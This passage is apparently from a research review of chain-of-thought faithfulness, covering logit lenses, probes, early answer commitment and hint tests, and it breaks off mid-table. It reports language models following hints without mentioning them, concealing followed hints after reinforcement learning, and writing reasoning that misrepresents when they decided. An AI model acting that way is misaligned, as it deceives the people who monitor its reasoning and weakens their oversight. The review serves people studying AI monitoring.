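That seems plausible, but it also makes the headline comparison less surprising. The lens was tested for "Paris" on a run without the added vector, so a gap between the two measurements doesn't show that steering moved an unreadable "Paris" into the output. The scoring also differed. Steering succeeded if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, usually up to five, whereas the lens succeeded only if it ranked the answer's first token highly at a single position. An output of "the city of Paris" would therefore pass the steering test but might fail the lens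 test. In the capitals example, the lens did best at layer 32, the last layer, where it gives the model's own next-token predictions. Its score of 0.056 therefore means that the unsteered model was rarely about to write the capital as its next token.

Nadaf applied the logit lens after steering. It still found almost nothing for the hard cases on Llama and Gemma, but it found much more on Mistral. For example, the instruction-tuned Mistral model's score for object colors rose from 0.012 to 0.918. Steering therefore seems to write the answer into directions the logit lens can read in Mistral, but to work some other way in Llama and Gemma.

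A tuned lens closed only one of 14 gaps (Nadaf's count for this check is slightly larger). But this version of the tuned lens could only rescale and shift each coordinate separately, so it could not have corrected even the toy model in the section on lenses, where the later layers swap two coordinates. The check therefore doesn't rule out that the answers were present in a different arrangement.

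A probe, a small neural network trained to read the hidden states, did better and recovered information in five of the ten cases, including the capitals example. Nadaf also trained a second probe on shuffled labels, to check that the first was reading the answer and not just learning which answers are common. For the colors of objects, the probes placed the right color in their top ten more than 80 per cent of the time, but so did the ones trained on shuffled labels, because there are few colors to choose from. None of the methods Nadaf tried, which did not include the J-lens, could read the other five cases.

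Those five cases show that an intervention can succeed without producing a readable answer, at least with these readouts. A professor's suggestion could similarly change how the model weighs the options without "professor" or "Jupiter" ever ranking highly in a lens.

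## When the answer forms inside the model and when the text states it

For most benchmark questions, nobody has worked out the hidden steps in advance, so researchers have no known step like "spider" to look for or swap. But they can see the model's final answer, so they can search for it in the hidden states at each point in a chain of thought and compare when it becomes readable with when the text states it. Researchers say that the model has committed once a readout gives the final answer and keeps giving it. They call the reasoning performative if the text then continues as though the question were still open.

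*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). It used two sets of four-option questions: MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad exam that mainly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions.

### Three ways to predict the answer early

The researchers compared three methods that use the beginning of a chain of thought to predict which option the model will finally choose, whether or not that option is correct.

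An attention probe reads the hidden states at all the tokens so far and learns how much weight to give each one. In its simplest form, after $n$ tokens it computes

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q^\top h_{\ell,t})}{\sum_{s \le n}\exp(q^\top h_{\ell,s})}, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W\sum_{t \le n}\alpha_t h_{\ell,t}\Big),$$

where training sets the vector $q$ and the matrix $W$, and $p$ gives a probability for each option. Boppana and colleagues trained one probe per layer on MMLU traces cut off at random points, and applied the same probes to GPQA-Diamond without retraining.

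In forced answering, the experimenter cuts the reasoning off, begins the final answer for the model, and reads the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. The third method used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor, which read the question and the reasoning so far and predicted the model's choice. It was told not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign of a preference.

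An ordinary linear probe, which reads the hidden state at only one token, predicted R1's answers on MMLU 32 per cent of the time, averaged over positions, while the attention probe predicted them 88 per cent of the time. An attention probe trained on random labels reached only 28 per cent, so the real one was not just learning to solve the questions. With only linear probes, the researchers would have found almost no early commitment in R1. If the hidden state at token 40 indicates option B and the next 200 don't, a linear probe at token 240 would miss it, but an attention probe could give most of its weight to token 40. Early success with the attention probe therefore means that the answer can be recovered from somewhere in the question or the text so far, not that the model represents it continuously.

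### Easy and hard questions

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved at similar rates. To summarize this, Boppana and colleagues divided the traces into bins of 5 per cent of their length, fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, and averaged the difference between the slopes of two curves. They call the result the performativity rate:

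| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

In one MMLU example, about what people meant by the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B more than 90 per cent from the first step. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. In another example, about the output of a line of Python 3, the probe at first favored the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, R1 wrote about the difference between the versions, and the probe switched answers at about the same time.

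The performativity rate measures how the gap between the two methods changes, not how large it is. If the probe rose from 60 to 90 per cent while the monitor rose from 30 to 60, the rate would be zero, even though the probe was ahead by 30 points throughout. This matters less for R1 on GPQA-Diamond, where the curves start close together.

The monitor's instructions also widen the gap. The probe always outputs an option, whereas the monitor must abstain until the text indicates a preference. A monitor that could use its own knowledge would often predict the answer to an easy question before R1 wrote anything. The comparison therefore measures what the text reveals, which is what matters for faithfulness, but the gap doesn't mean that a well-informed reader would be surprised by the answer.

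In smaller versions of R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, probes could read the answer only later in the reasoning, and the gap between probe and monitor was smaller. Boppana and colleagues suggest that smaller models reason more faithfully because they need the reasoning more. But the probes were also less accurate on these models (55 to 73 per cent), and at 14 and 32 billion parameters they worked at some layers and failed at others for no obvious reason. Weaker probes would narrow the gap even if the smaller models were no more faithful.

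### Backtracking and stopping early

If a model that has already settled on an answer writes "wait, let me reconsider", the text misrepresents its state. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark every step where the text showed backtracking, a sudden insight or reconsideration. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90 per cent throughout. Those traces had 0.020 of these events per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

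These turns are roughly twice as common when the model is less certain, which suggests that many of them reflect real uncertainty. The paper's abstract goes further, saying they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe. The figures don't support that, because the steadily confident traces still contained turns at about half the usual rate.

Within a trace, the timing of written reconsiderations relative to large shifts in the probe was inconsistent. On MMLU, R1's text showed reconsideration about twice as often in the ten steps after a shift as at other times, but on GPQA-Diamond it didn't. In GPT-OSS, the reconsideration tended to come before the shift. The pattern also changed with the size of the window and of the shift, so a reader can infer little from a single "wait" about whether the model's internal answer has just changed.

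The researchers also used the probe to end the reasoning early. Stopping when the probe's confidence reached 95 per cent kept 97 per cent of R1's performance on MMLU and saved 68 per cent of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80 per cent also kept 97 per cent of performance and saved half the tokens. The abstract gives savings of up to 80 and 30 per cent, respectively. Much of the reasoning on the hard questions was therefore also unnecessary for the answer, even though the performativity rate was near zero. Both results can hold because a model can state its answer halfway through the text and then keep checking it.

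### Following the answer with the logit lens

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared when the answer forms inside the model with when the text states it. They tested nine open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, planning, science and general knowledge. They split each chain of thought into steps and applied the logit lens at the end of each one. They counted a step as committed if the lens gave the correct answer's token a probability above 0.3, and they counted the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer, or a variant of it, had appeared in it.

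Belief-CoT Agreement (BCA) is the share of steps on which these two yes-or-no labels match. The convergence timing gap is the number of steps by which the readout gets there before the text:

$$\mathrm{BCA} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[b_t = c_t], \qquad \mathrm{gap} = t_{\text{text}} - t_{\text{readout}},$$

where $b_t$ is the label from the lens at step $t$ and $c_t$ is the label from the text.

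Suppose a trace has ten steps, the readout crosses 0.3 at step 3 and stays above it, and the text states the answer at step 9. The labels match at steps 1 and 2, when neither the readout nor the text has reached the answer, and at steps 9 and 10, when both have. They differ at steps 3 through 8. BCA is therefore 4/10, and the gap is 9 − 3 = 6.

Mean agreement was 61.9 per cent, ranging from 4.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B on the planning benchmark ProsQA to 91.6 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Agreement depended more on the benchmark than on the model. In one ProsQA trace, the 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation gave the correct answer a probability above 0.8 from the first step, then wrote more than 30 other steps tracing a path through the problem.

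The researchers sorted about 168,000 mismatches into five overlapping categories. The largest, at 58 per cent, was "confabulated" steps, which they describe as text the model writes after its answer has stabilized. The label refers only to this timing, so a confabulated step can still be correct. The steps in the ProsQA trace, for example, were logically valid.

### What the agreement score counts

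The score is based on the correct answer, whereas Boppana and colleagues track the answer the model ends up giving. If a model commits early to a wrong answer and argues for it at length, the correct token may never cross 0.3 and the correct answer may never appear in the text. BCA is then a perfect 1.0. Li, Yang and colleagues help by reporting results separately for right and wrong answers, but the headline average still combines scores that are high for two different reasons.

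Steps where neither the readout nor the text has reached the answer count as agreement, with the same weight as later steps where both have. In the worked example, a broken readout that never crossed 0.3 would match the text on the first eight steps and score 8/10, twice the score of the working readout. The later the text states the answer, the more steps an insensitive readout can match. Without such a readout's score as a baseline, it is hard to say whether 61.9 per cent is low.

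The label for when the text states the answer is also crude. In one solution by Qwen2.5-14B, a step derives a lower bound of 16 from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and the next step says "Therefore, the minimum value is 16." The lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00 at the first step and 1.00 at the second. Because the string "16" had already appeared in the derivation, the text stated the answer before the lens detected it under the paper's rule. The timing gap was generally negative on MMLU-Pro. This could be partly because text that only lists the options might count as stating the answer, if the answer is an option letter. The scores on that benchmark also fall into two groups, with four models near 0.9 and five between 0.13 and 0.25. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.897 and its R1-distilled counterpart 0.231. A split that sharp may result more from how the models format their answers than from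 how they reason.

These problems affect the 58 per cent figure directly. The detector labels a step "confabulated" if the two labels differ and the readout changes by less than 0.02. A readout that stays near zero even after the text has stated the answer also meets the second condition. All 5,880 mismatches in Gemma 3 27B, whose design compresses its output probabilities, were labelled confabulated. Leaving that model out only lowers the share to 56.5 per cent, but about 85 per cent of confabulated steps came from traces where the readout was not at least two steps ahead of the text. Li, Yang and colleagues take this to mean that confabulation is more than a side effect of early commitment. It could also mean that many of the steps don't follow an early commitment. Even in the model where early commitment was most common, the readout was two or more steps ahead in only 44 per cent of traces.

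Another analysis found that the committed answer did not change during any of 1,704 confabulated steps. The average probability in these steps was 0.85, so they seem to come after commitment. But the researchers had selected them because the probability barely changed. If a check had found a mistake and changed the answer, the probability would have changed too, and the detector would have put that step in a different category.

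The paper also reports that reasoning improves accuracy most where agreement is lowest, with a correlation of −0.42 across 35 combinations of model and benchmark. Without the ProsQA benchmark, the correlation is +0.09. The ProsQA results are puzzling because models answered almost none of its questions correctly without reasoning, yet the lens often showed the correct answer early in the trace. Its answers are invented words such as "wumpus" and "impus", which may share tokens. If the lens was detecting a shared token, a high probability would not show that the model had picked the right answer.

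### Checking one readout against another

Li, Yang and colleagues tested whether the logit lens was missing answers or showing false ones by comparing it with Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into a second prompt and has the model put it into words. At middle layers, the two methods agreed on 75.6 per cent of 8,864 steps from three models. In almost all of the other 24.4 per cent, Patchscopes found the correct answer and the logit lens didn't.

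The authors conclude that the logit lens is conservative and that their BCA values are therefore lower bounds. The logit lens does seem conservative, although Patchscopes may have computed some of the answers during its second run. But this doesn't make the BCA values lower bounds, because adding a missed commitment raises agreement if the text has already stated the answer and lowers it if the text hasn't. In the worked example, a more sensitive readout that crossed the threshold at step 1 would lower BCA from 4/10 to 2/10 and widen the gap from 6 to 8. Because the readouts disagree on a quarter of steps, the choice between them could change the measured timing considerably.

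The tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer, agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2 per cent of steps in four combinations of model and benchmark. This makes it less likely that the results there depend on the logit lens's particular form. However, two lenses can agree on nearly every step because neither gives the answer much probability. Agreement on the steps where at least one lens crosses the threshold would be more informative.

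The researchers also tested whether the direction they were reading affects the output:

$$\tilde h = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d,$$

where $\hat d$ is the unembedding direction of the correct answer's token. With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the direction. With $\alpha = 10$, it leaves nine times the original amount pointing the opposite way. The researchers tried strengths of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported whichever changed the answer's probability most. In the most striking case, the R1 distillation at 32 billion parameters on ProsQA, 55 per cent of answers switched between right and wrong. That is 11 of 20 questions, and the highest of four layers as well as the strongest of four interventions. At strengths of 5 and 10, some outputs collapsed into repeated fragments such as "ump", so part of the effect is general disruption. On GPQA-Diamond, the same test changed between 0 and 10 per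 cent of answers. The swaps of intermediates in the previous section are better evidence of causal use, because they predict which new answer should appear.

### Whether a readable answer is a decision

A probe can find an answer in the hidden states because the model is about to write it, even if the model has not committed to it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this distinction by giving Qwen3.5-4B synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the text mentioned a wrong candidate, a probe trained to predict the next candidate named was right 97 per cent of the time, while a probe trained at the same token to predict the final answer was right 22 per cent of the time, close to its chance level of 19 per cent. The final answer became readable with high accuracy only about one token before the text stated it.

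This is a serious concern for the logit lens, which reads hidden states in terms of upcoming tokens. The jump from 0.00 to 1.00 in the Cauchy-Schwarz example suggests that the model is about to write "16" more than that it has just solved the problem. The concern matters less for the MMLU results. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*, the final answer was much easier to read from the hidden states than the next option mentioned. The probe beat its baseline by 40 points even before the text had referred to any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 80 per cent of the time and the correct one 12 per cent of the time. The probe's early answers on this kind of exam therefore do seem to predict the model's final answer.

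The researchers can't tell which difference between the two experiments reversed the result, because the model, task, positions and probe all changed together. The probe does seem to matter. A quarter of the way through the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation, a version of the probe limited to the last 64 tokens predicted the final option 29 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 27 per cent.

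Readouts that rely on questioning a model have a similar weakness. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) studies an open model that persistently gives an answer at odds with the question's premise, and uses a second model to answer questions about hidden states. It reports that in a control test, rewording the question to the second model raised the number of correct readings from 2 to 11 out of 16, with the hidden states unchanged.

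Forced answering doesn't require trained probes, but interrupting a model changes what it is doing. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested two versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, on 100 addition problems. Without any written reasoning, they answered 99 and 98 correctly. When Dalton stopped them two-thirds of the way through a written solution, they got only 17 to 22 right, depending on which version had written it. With the whole solution, they got 89 to 96 right. One likely reason for the drop is that an unfinished sum pulls the forced answer toward a partial result. The recovery with the whole solution could come from completing the sum, recomputing it or verifying an answer that was available all along.

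Dalton also took ten written solutions that ended in a wrong answer, on problems that both versions solved without reasoning. Given these solutions, one version repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the other seven times. Later text can therefore override an answer that is available at the start, so a correct early readout is not enough to show commitment. The readout also has to stay the same to the end, and preferably remain the same even if the text is changed.

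Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, build that stability into their definition. For yes-or-no questions, they add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each possible verdict and take the difference,

$$\delta_t = \log P(\text{yes} \mid \text{text up to } t) - \log P(\text{no} \mid \text{text up to } t).$$

The model counts as committed from the first point where $\delta_t$ favors its eventual answer by at least 2 (about 88 per cent confidence) and doesn't switch before the text gives the verdict. On short tasks such as deciding whether a sum is even, Qwen3-4B committed 17 to 31 tokens before its verdict on average. It also committed before the verdict when its answer was wrong, where BCA would have followed the other option. The responses had a fixed five-line format with the verdict at the end, so the model had to write the remaining lines whether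 or not it needed them. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the reasoning is unfaithful.

On longer problems, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made models answer after every sentence of their reasoning and compared each answer with the final one. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. That sentence came 13 to 23 per cent of the way through the reasoning for Gemma 4 and 43 to 68 per cent for gpt-oss-20b. Before that sentence, models often gave other answers with some confidence and then dropped them, and the same answers tended to recur when a model tried the problem again.

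The researchers found that the model family mattered more than the difficulty of the task, which seems to conflict with the contrast between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. But they excluded every problem the model could answer without reasoning, which is where one would expect the most performative text. They also didn't measure when the text first stated the answer. The decisive sentence may often be the one that states it, in which case the answer appears in the text as soon as it forms inside the model.

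### Unfaithful text, or checking and explaining

Once a model has committed to an answer, the sentences that follow can't have produced that commitment. If they describe a search that is already over, as R1's claim that it needed to recall the "New World Order" seems to, they mislead the reader about how certain the model is and when it decided. On this reading, the text is unfaithful even if every factual statement in it is true. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) pushes the hidden states toward a wrong answer before the reasoning begins, and finds that the models then support that answer with false premises, or state true premises and draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. This shows that a model can produce reasons to fit an answer, although in this experiment the researchers imposed the answer from outside.

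Text written after the model has settled on an answer can also have an honest purpose. A person who recalls an answer may still check it or explain the reasons for it, and the models were asked to do something similar. R1's prompt told it to analyze the question step by step before answering. A derivation written after the decision can also accurately explain why the answer is right, or even how the model found it. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) accordingly separates three kinds of faithfulness: whether the text stops once the answer is recoverable, whether its premises support its conclusion, and whether its steps caused the answer. A valid proof followed by a long restatement lacks only the first kind.

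Li, Yang and colleagues ran two tests of whether the answer depends on confabulated steps. In one, they cut the reasoning off at such a step and asked for an answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step in the same trace, and 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. The comparison with random cuts favors the confabulated step, because the researchers had picked the one where the correct answer had the highest probability, while a random cut could fall before the model had made any progress. The nearby cut is a fairer comparison, and the advantage over it came mainly from tasks with simple answers, such as ordering objects by clues (8.0 points). It disappeared on competition mathematics and GPQA-Diamond.

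In the other test, they kept the rest of the reasoning and replaced the words of one confabulated step with text of the same length from an unrelated trace. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Replacing a different step lowered it by about 2 points. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles where each step builds closely on others, the replacement lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

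Together, the tests suggest only that, on many questions with simple answers, the model doesn't need the particular words of such a step to give its answer. The rest of the trace was still there and could have supplied the same information, so the tests don't establish the authors' claim that the model actively ignores those words. Replacing any other single step made a difference of only 2 points, so the test can barely distinguish needed steps from unneeded ones. Scalena and colleagues altered more of the text at once. When they changed 20 per cent of the numbers after the decisive sentence, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer 95 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent when they kept only the text up to that sentence and changed numbers there. When they changed half the later numbers, it kept its answer only 72 per cent of the time, so the later text could still influence the result.

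Training can also reduce the reasoning a model writes after it has committed to an answer. Parekh and Goyal withheld reward from traces that a probe classified as continuing past that point. On programming problems, the share of such traces fell from 27 to 8 per cent. The trained model solved 18 per cent of the 131 test problems, compared with 21 per cent for a model trained without the filter. That difference of about four problems is too small to show whether the missing text was useful.

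None of these tests can distinguish checking from padding, because a check that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged. Distinguishing them requires cases where the reasoning contains an error. Li, Yang and colleagues report a small result of this kind, in which they added "Wait, let me verify each step..." to completed reasoning and let the model continue. On 40 logical deduction problems, Qwen 3.5 9B improved from 27.5 to 77.5 per cent, but on PrOntoQA, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 87.5 to 65 per cent. Verification can therefore change answers when an experimenter prompts it. To test whether a model's unprompted "let me double-check" also does so, researchers could plant an error in the reasoning just before the model commits to an answer and count how often the model catches it afterwards.

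## Hints that change the answer but go unmentioned

A more common experiment adds a hint to the question instead of an error to the reasoning. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as the professor's suggestion in the Jupiter example. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

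*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of test. One of its cues was a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The cues lowered accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks by up to 36 percentage points, and the models usually argued for the wrong answers without mentioning the cue. A study by Chen, Benton and colleagues, presented in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), extended the test to reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time on average.

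### Which cases the test counts

The test uses only the questions on which the model switches, and these are not a random sample. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, told models from three open families that a professor, a friend or a dog thought the answer was a given option. On average, the hint raised that option's log-odds by a roughly constant amount $\delta$:

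$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \delta,$$

where $p$ is the option's probability without the hint and $p'$ its probability with it. If $\delta$ is 1.6, an option at 0.10 rises to 0.35 and an option at 0.40 rises to 0.77. A hint test would probably count only the second case, although the hint had the same effect on the log-odds in both. The switches therefore come disproportionately from questions where the model already leaned toward the hinted option and may have had reasons of its own for choosing it.

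The shift in answers persisted when the prompt warned that the source was inaccurate. Some of the small models wrote that they were relying on the source. Qwen 3.5 2B wrote "I must trust the Dog's intuition", which is a bad reason but may well be a faithful report of why it gave its answer.

### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

Researchers also have to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three automatic classifiers on the same 10,276 cases in which 12 open-weight models had switched to a wrong hinted answer. The first, a list of 38 text patterns, found an acknowledgement in 74.4 per cent of cases. The second added a panel of three language models to check the cases the patterns missed, which raised the rate to 82.6 per cent. The third used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the text treated the hint as a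 reason for the answer, and gave a rate of 69.7 per cent. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate was 94.8 per cent with the patterns and panel and 74.8 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Chen and colleagues had reported 39 per cent, but they used different prompts and a different version of the model.

The methods disagreed most when a person suggested the answer. The patterns and panel gave an acknowledgement rate of 97.3 per cent, compared with 53.9 per cent from Sonnet. A typical text says that the professor suggested B, and that after careful analysis the model also arrives at B. The patterns count this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet doesn't, because the text presents the analysis as independent. Young considers both readings defensible. The stricter reading seems better for measuring faithfulness here, because the model chose another option when nobody suggested B, and its claim to have reached B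 independently is therefore probably false. The mention is still useful for monitoring, since it alerts the reader to the hint.

Models were least likely to acknowledge a hint presented as their own earlier answer. In Young's companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), Sonnet classified 35.5 per cent of those cases overall as acknowledging the hint, and 16.7 per cent of GPT-OSS-120B's.

### Newer models and less obvious hints

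Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, on science questions that each model could usually answer correctly. When given a simple hint that stated the answer, every model chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint more often than it chose that option when there was no hint. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 figure may be too high, because OpenAI shows users a summary of the model's reasoning, which can omit a mention of the hint that was in the original.

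The results were very different when the model had to work out the hint. One such hint assigns A = 0, B = 1 and so on, and gives the answer as the letter for (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2 and the hinted option is C. Silent following rose by at most 5 points with hints like this, and models that followed them wrote out the calculation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposes in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that people treat a chain of thought as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, rather than as a narrative. On that view, a model needs to write down a hint only if it must decode the hint rather than copy it.

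The need to decode hints in writing can't fully explain why models mention them, however. Dhoot and Hao also measured how well each model decoded hints with no written reasoning. Even when a model could decode a hint this way, it concealed the hint in fewer than 30 per cent of the cases where it followed one. The models therefore often mentioned hints they could have used silently, and further training could change that. *Where does hint following and concealment arise*, a case study of one line of models, reports that after reinforcement learning the model filtered out bad hints but concealed the ones it followed.

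Where a cue appears also affects how often models say they are following it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, told 15 open-weight models about a user's views, such as liberal or conservative, and then asked for a judgment on a related issue. The identically worded information came either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. Among answers that matched the user's views, all 15 models stated a decision to tailor the answer less often when the information came from the tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Some matches may be coincidences, since each issue had two sides and only 43 to 58 per cent of answers matched the cue, but this affects the absolute rates more than the comparison between the two positions.

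### Whether a silent text is unfaithful or incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that a text can omit a hint and still be faithful, began by reproducing the usual result. They tested Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma 3 4B on three sets of questions that require combining facts. They used three hints:

- **Professor:** a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a given option.
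- **Metadata:** a tag in the prompt that contains the answer.
- **Black squares:** marks next to the correct options in worked examples, and next to the hinted option in the question itself.

They found that at least 80 per cent of the texts that accompanied a switch did not acknowledge the hint. For the metadata and black squares, nearly all the texts left it out. Two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B, did somewhat better on one set of questions, with rates of omission as low as 65 per cent.

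These labels cover quite different behavior. Given the professor's hint on one set of science questions, Llama-3-8B produced 318 texts labelled unfaithful, but only 78 were usable in the next test, largely because many of the others were empty or contained only end-of-text markers. For Qwen-3-32B, the judge labelled 55 of 84 texts on one set unfaithful, although the paper notes elsewhere that all of the model's texts on that set contained the hint's words.

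The hinted answer could also be correct, because the researchers chose it at random from the options the model had not picked. In one example, a model had to say what ancient environment fossilized wood in an Arizona desert indicates. It first chose desert, then switched to the correct answer, forest, after the professor's hint. Its explanation, that forests are dominated by trees, gives sound evidence but doesn't mention the professor.

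The researchers then applied two other measures to the texts labelled unfaithful. The filler-token measure replaces the whole text with "..." and counts the text as faithful if the answer changes. The unlearning measure trains the model to forget one written step and checks whether this changes the answer it gives without reasoning. The filler-token measure counted more than 20 per cent of the texts as faithful in many settings, and about 60 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B with black squares. The unlearning measure counted at least half as faithful for Llama-3.2-3B in every setting. On one set of questions, however, neither measure counted any of Gemma's 83 texts with the professor's hint as faithful.

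These results don't contradict the hint test, because both measures test whether the text contributes to the answer, and a text can do so while leaving out where its conclusion came from. The unlearning measure is also lenient, because a text passes if forgetting any one step changes the answer. For Gemma on the science questions, forgetting a step also changed 7.5 per cent of answers to other questions. At that rate, about a third of texts with five steps would pass by chance, and 34 per cent passed. Chance can't explain the best result for Llama-3.2-3B, where 97 per cent passed and only about 3 per cent of other answers changed.

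### Sampling until a text mentions the hint

Zaman and Srivastava reasoned that if a text is silent only because it is a compressed account, other samples from the same model should sometimes mention the hint. They drew 128 responses to each question and kept the $n$ responses that followed the hint, of which $c$ acknowledged it. The chance that at least one of $k$ responses drawn from these acknowledges the hint is

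$$\mathrm{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

If two of ten responses acknowledge the hint, faithful@1 is 0.20 and faithful@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. With the professor's hint, Gemma's average came close to 0.9 at $k = 16$, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the other two hints, the small models' scores hardly rose. Qwen-3-32B's scores rose with all three hints, but rose most with the professor's.

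This shows that the models can often mention the professor, but it doesn't show that the texts omitting him are merely incomplete. The score rises with $k$ whenever $c$ is above zero, so a model that acknowledged the hint in a random 13 per cent of its texts would also reach 0.9 at $k = 16$. The researchers argue that random acknowledgement would produce similar growth for every hint, so the flat curves are evidence against it. But random acknowledgement at a rate of 1 per cent would reach only 0.15 at $k = 16$, so different rates for different hints could produce both the rising and the flat curves.

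The paper's abstract attributes much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits, but the experiment allowed more attempts without letting any one text run longer. Chen and colleagues also found that Claude's texts were about 1.4 times as long when they didn't mention the hint as when they did, which makes lack of space an unlikely explanation. A monitor normally sees only one text, so faithful@1 is the relevant figure for oversight.

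The automatic judge is another weakness. The researchers used gpt-oss-20b to decide whether a text acknowledged the hint, and checked its decisions against their own labels for 100 texts. It agreed with them on 80, with a precision of 36 per cent and a recall of 31 per cent. These figures imply that the researchers found 16 acknowledgements and the judge found 14, with only five in common. A judge that labelled every text as not acknowledging the hint would have agreed with the researchers on 84.

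The judge's overall rate was close to the human one, so the finding that most texts are silent probably holds. The researchers also repeated the filler-token and unlearning tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words and got much the same results. The judge's errors matter more for faithful@k, where a single false acknowledgement among many samples counts as a success. The judge wrongly found an acknowledgement in about 11 per cent of silent texts. If such errors were independent, they alone would produce a score of about 0.85 at $k = 16$. The errors can't be that common everywhere, because the curves for the other hints are flat, but they may be concentrated in texts that mention the professor only in passing. GPT-4o made only one such error on the same 100 texts, so recalculating faithful@k with it would be a useful check.

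### Hint words in the attention outputs

To see whether an unmentioned hint is still present inside the model, Zaman and Srivastava used the logit lens. They applied it to the output of attention and not to the full hidden state:

$$\mathrm{logits}_{\ell,t} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(z_{\ell,t}),$$

where $z_{\ell,t}$ is what attention adds at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. This is a sensible place to look, because attention is how information from the hint reaches later positions. The researchers took texts without any of the hint's words, found every position where such a word ranked in the lens's top five at any layer, and examined the nine tokens around it.

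Hint words often surfaced near "answer", at contrasting words like "however", in phrases like "considering these", and at the numbers that begin each step. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, their scores peaked twice between layers 20 and 25. The researchers find the step numbers most intriguing because hint words there suggest that the hint may shape the argument from early on. The patterns varied between models, and Gemma showed none of them on two of the three sets of questions with the metadata hint.

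These patterns are limited evidence because the researchers analyzed only positions with a hint word in the top five, which guaranteed a high score in at least one layer. Searching every layer at every position also makes chance matches more likely. Chains of thought are full of step numbers and the word "answer", so the researchers would need to know how often hint words surface at those places compared with everywhere else. The peak in the later layers may be due to the lens as much as the model, because the logit lens generally works best there. Normalization also complicates the results because it rescales a weak attention output to the same size as a strong one.

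The paper reports no control with unhinted prompts, so it doesn't estimate how often the same words appear by chance. "Stanford" would rarely appear by chance in a question about fossils, so some of these readings probably do come from the hint. But even that control would show only that the hint is decodable, so the researchers would also need cases where the prompt included the hint and the model kept its answer. Blocking attention from the step numbers to the hint would then test whether the model uses the information it gets this way.

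### Dividing the hint's effect between two routes

A hint can change the answer directly, when the model looks back at it while answering, or through the text, when it leads the model to write a different argument. Causal mediation analysis separates the two routes by combining questions and texts from different runs. Suppose the probability of the hinted answer is as follows:

| Question | Reasoning placed after it | Probability of the hinted answer |
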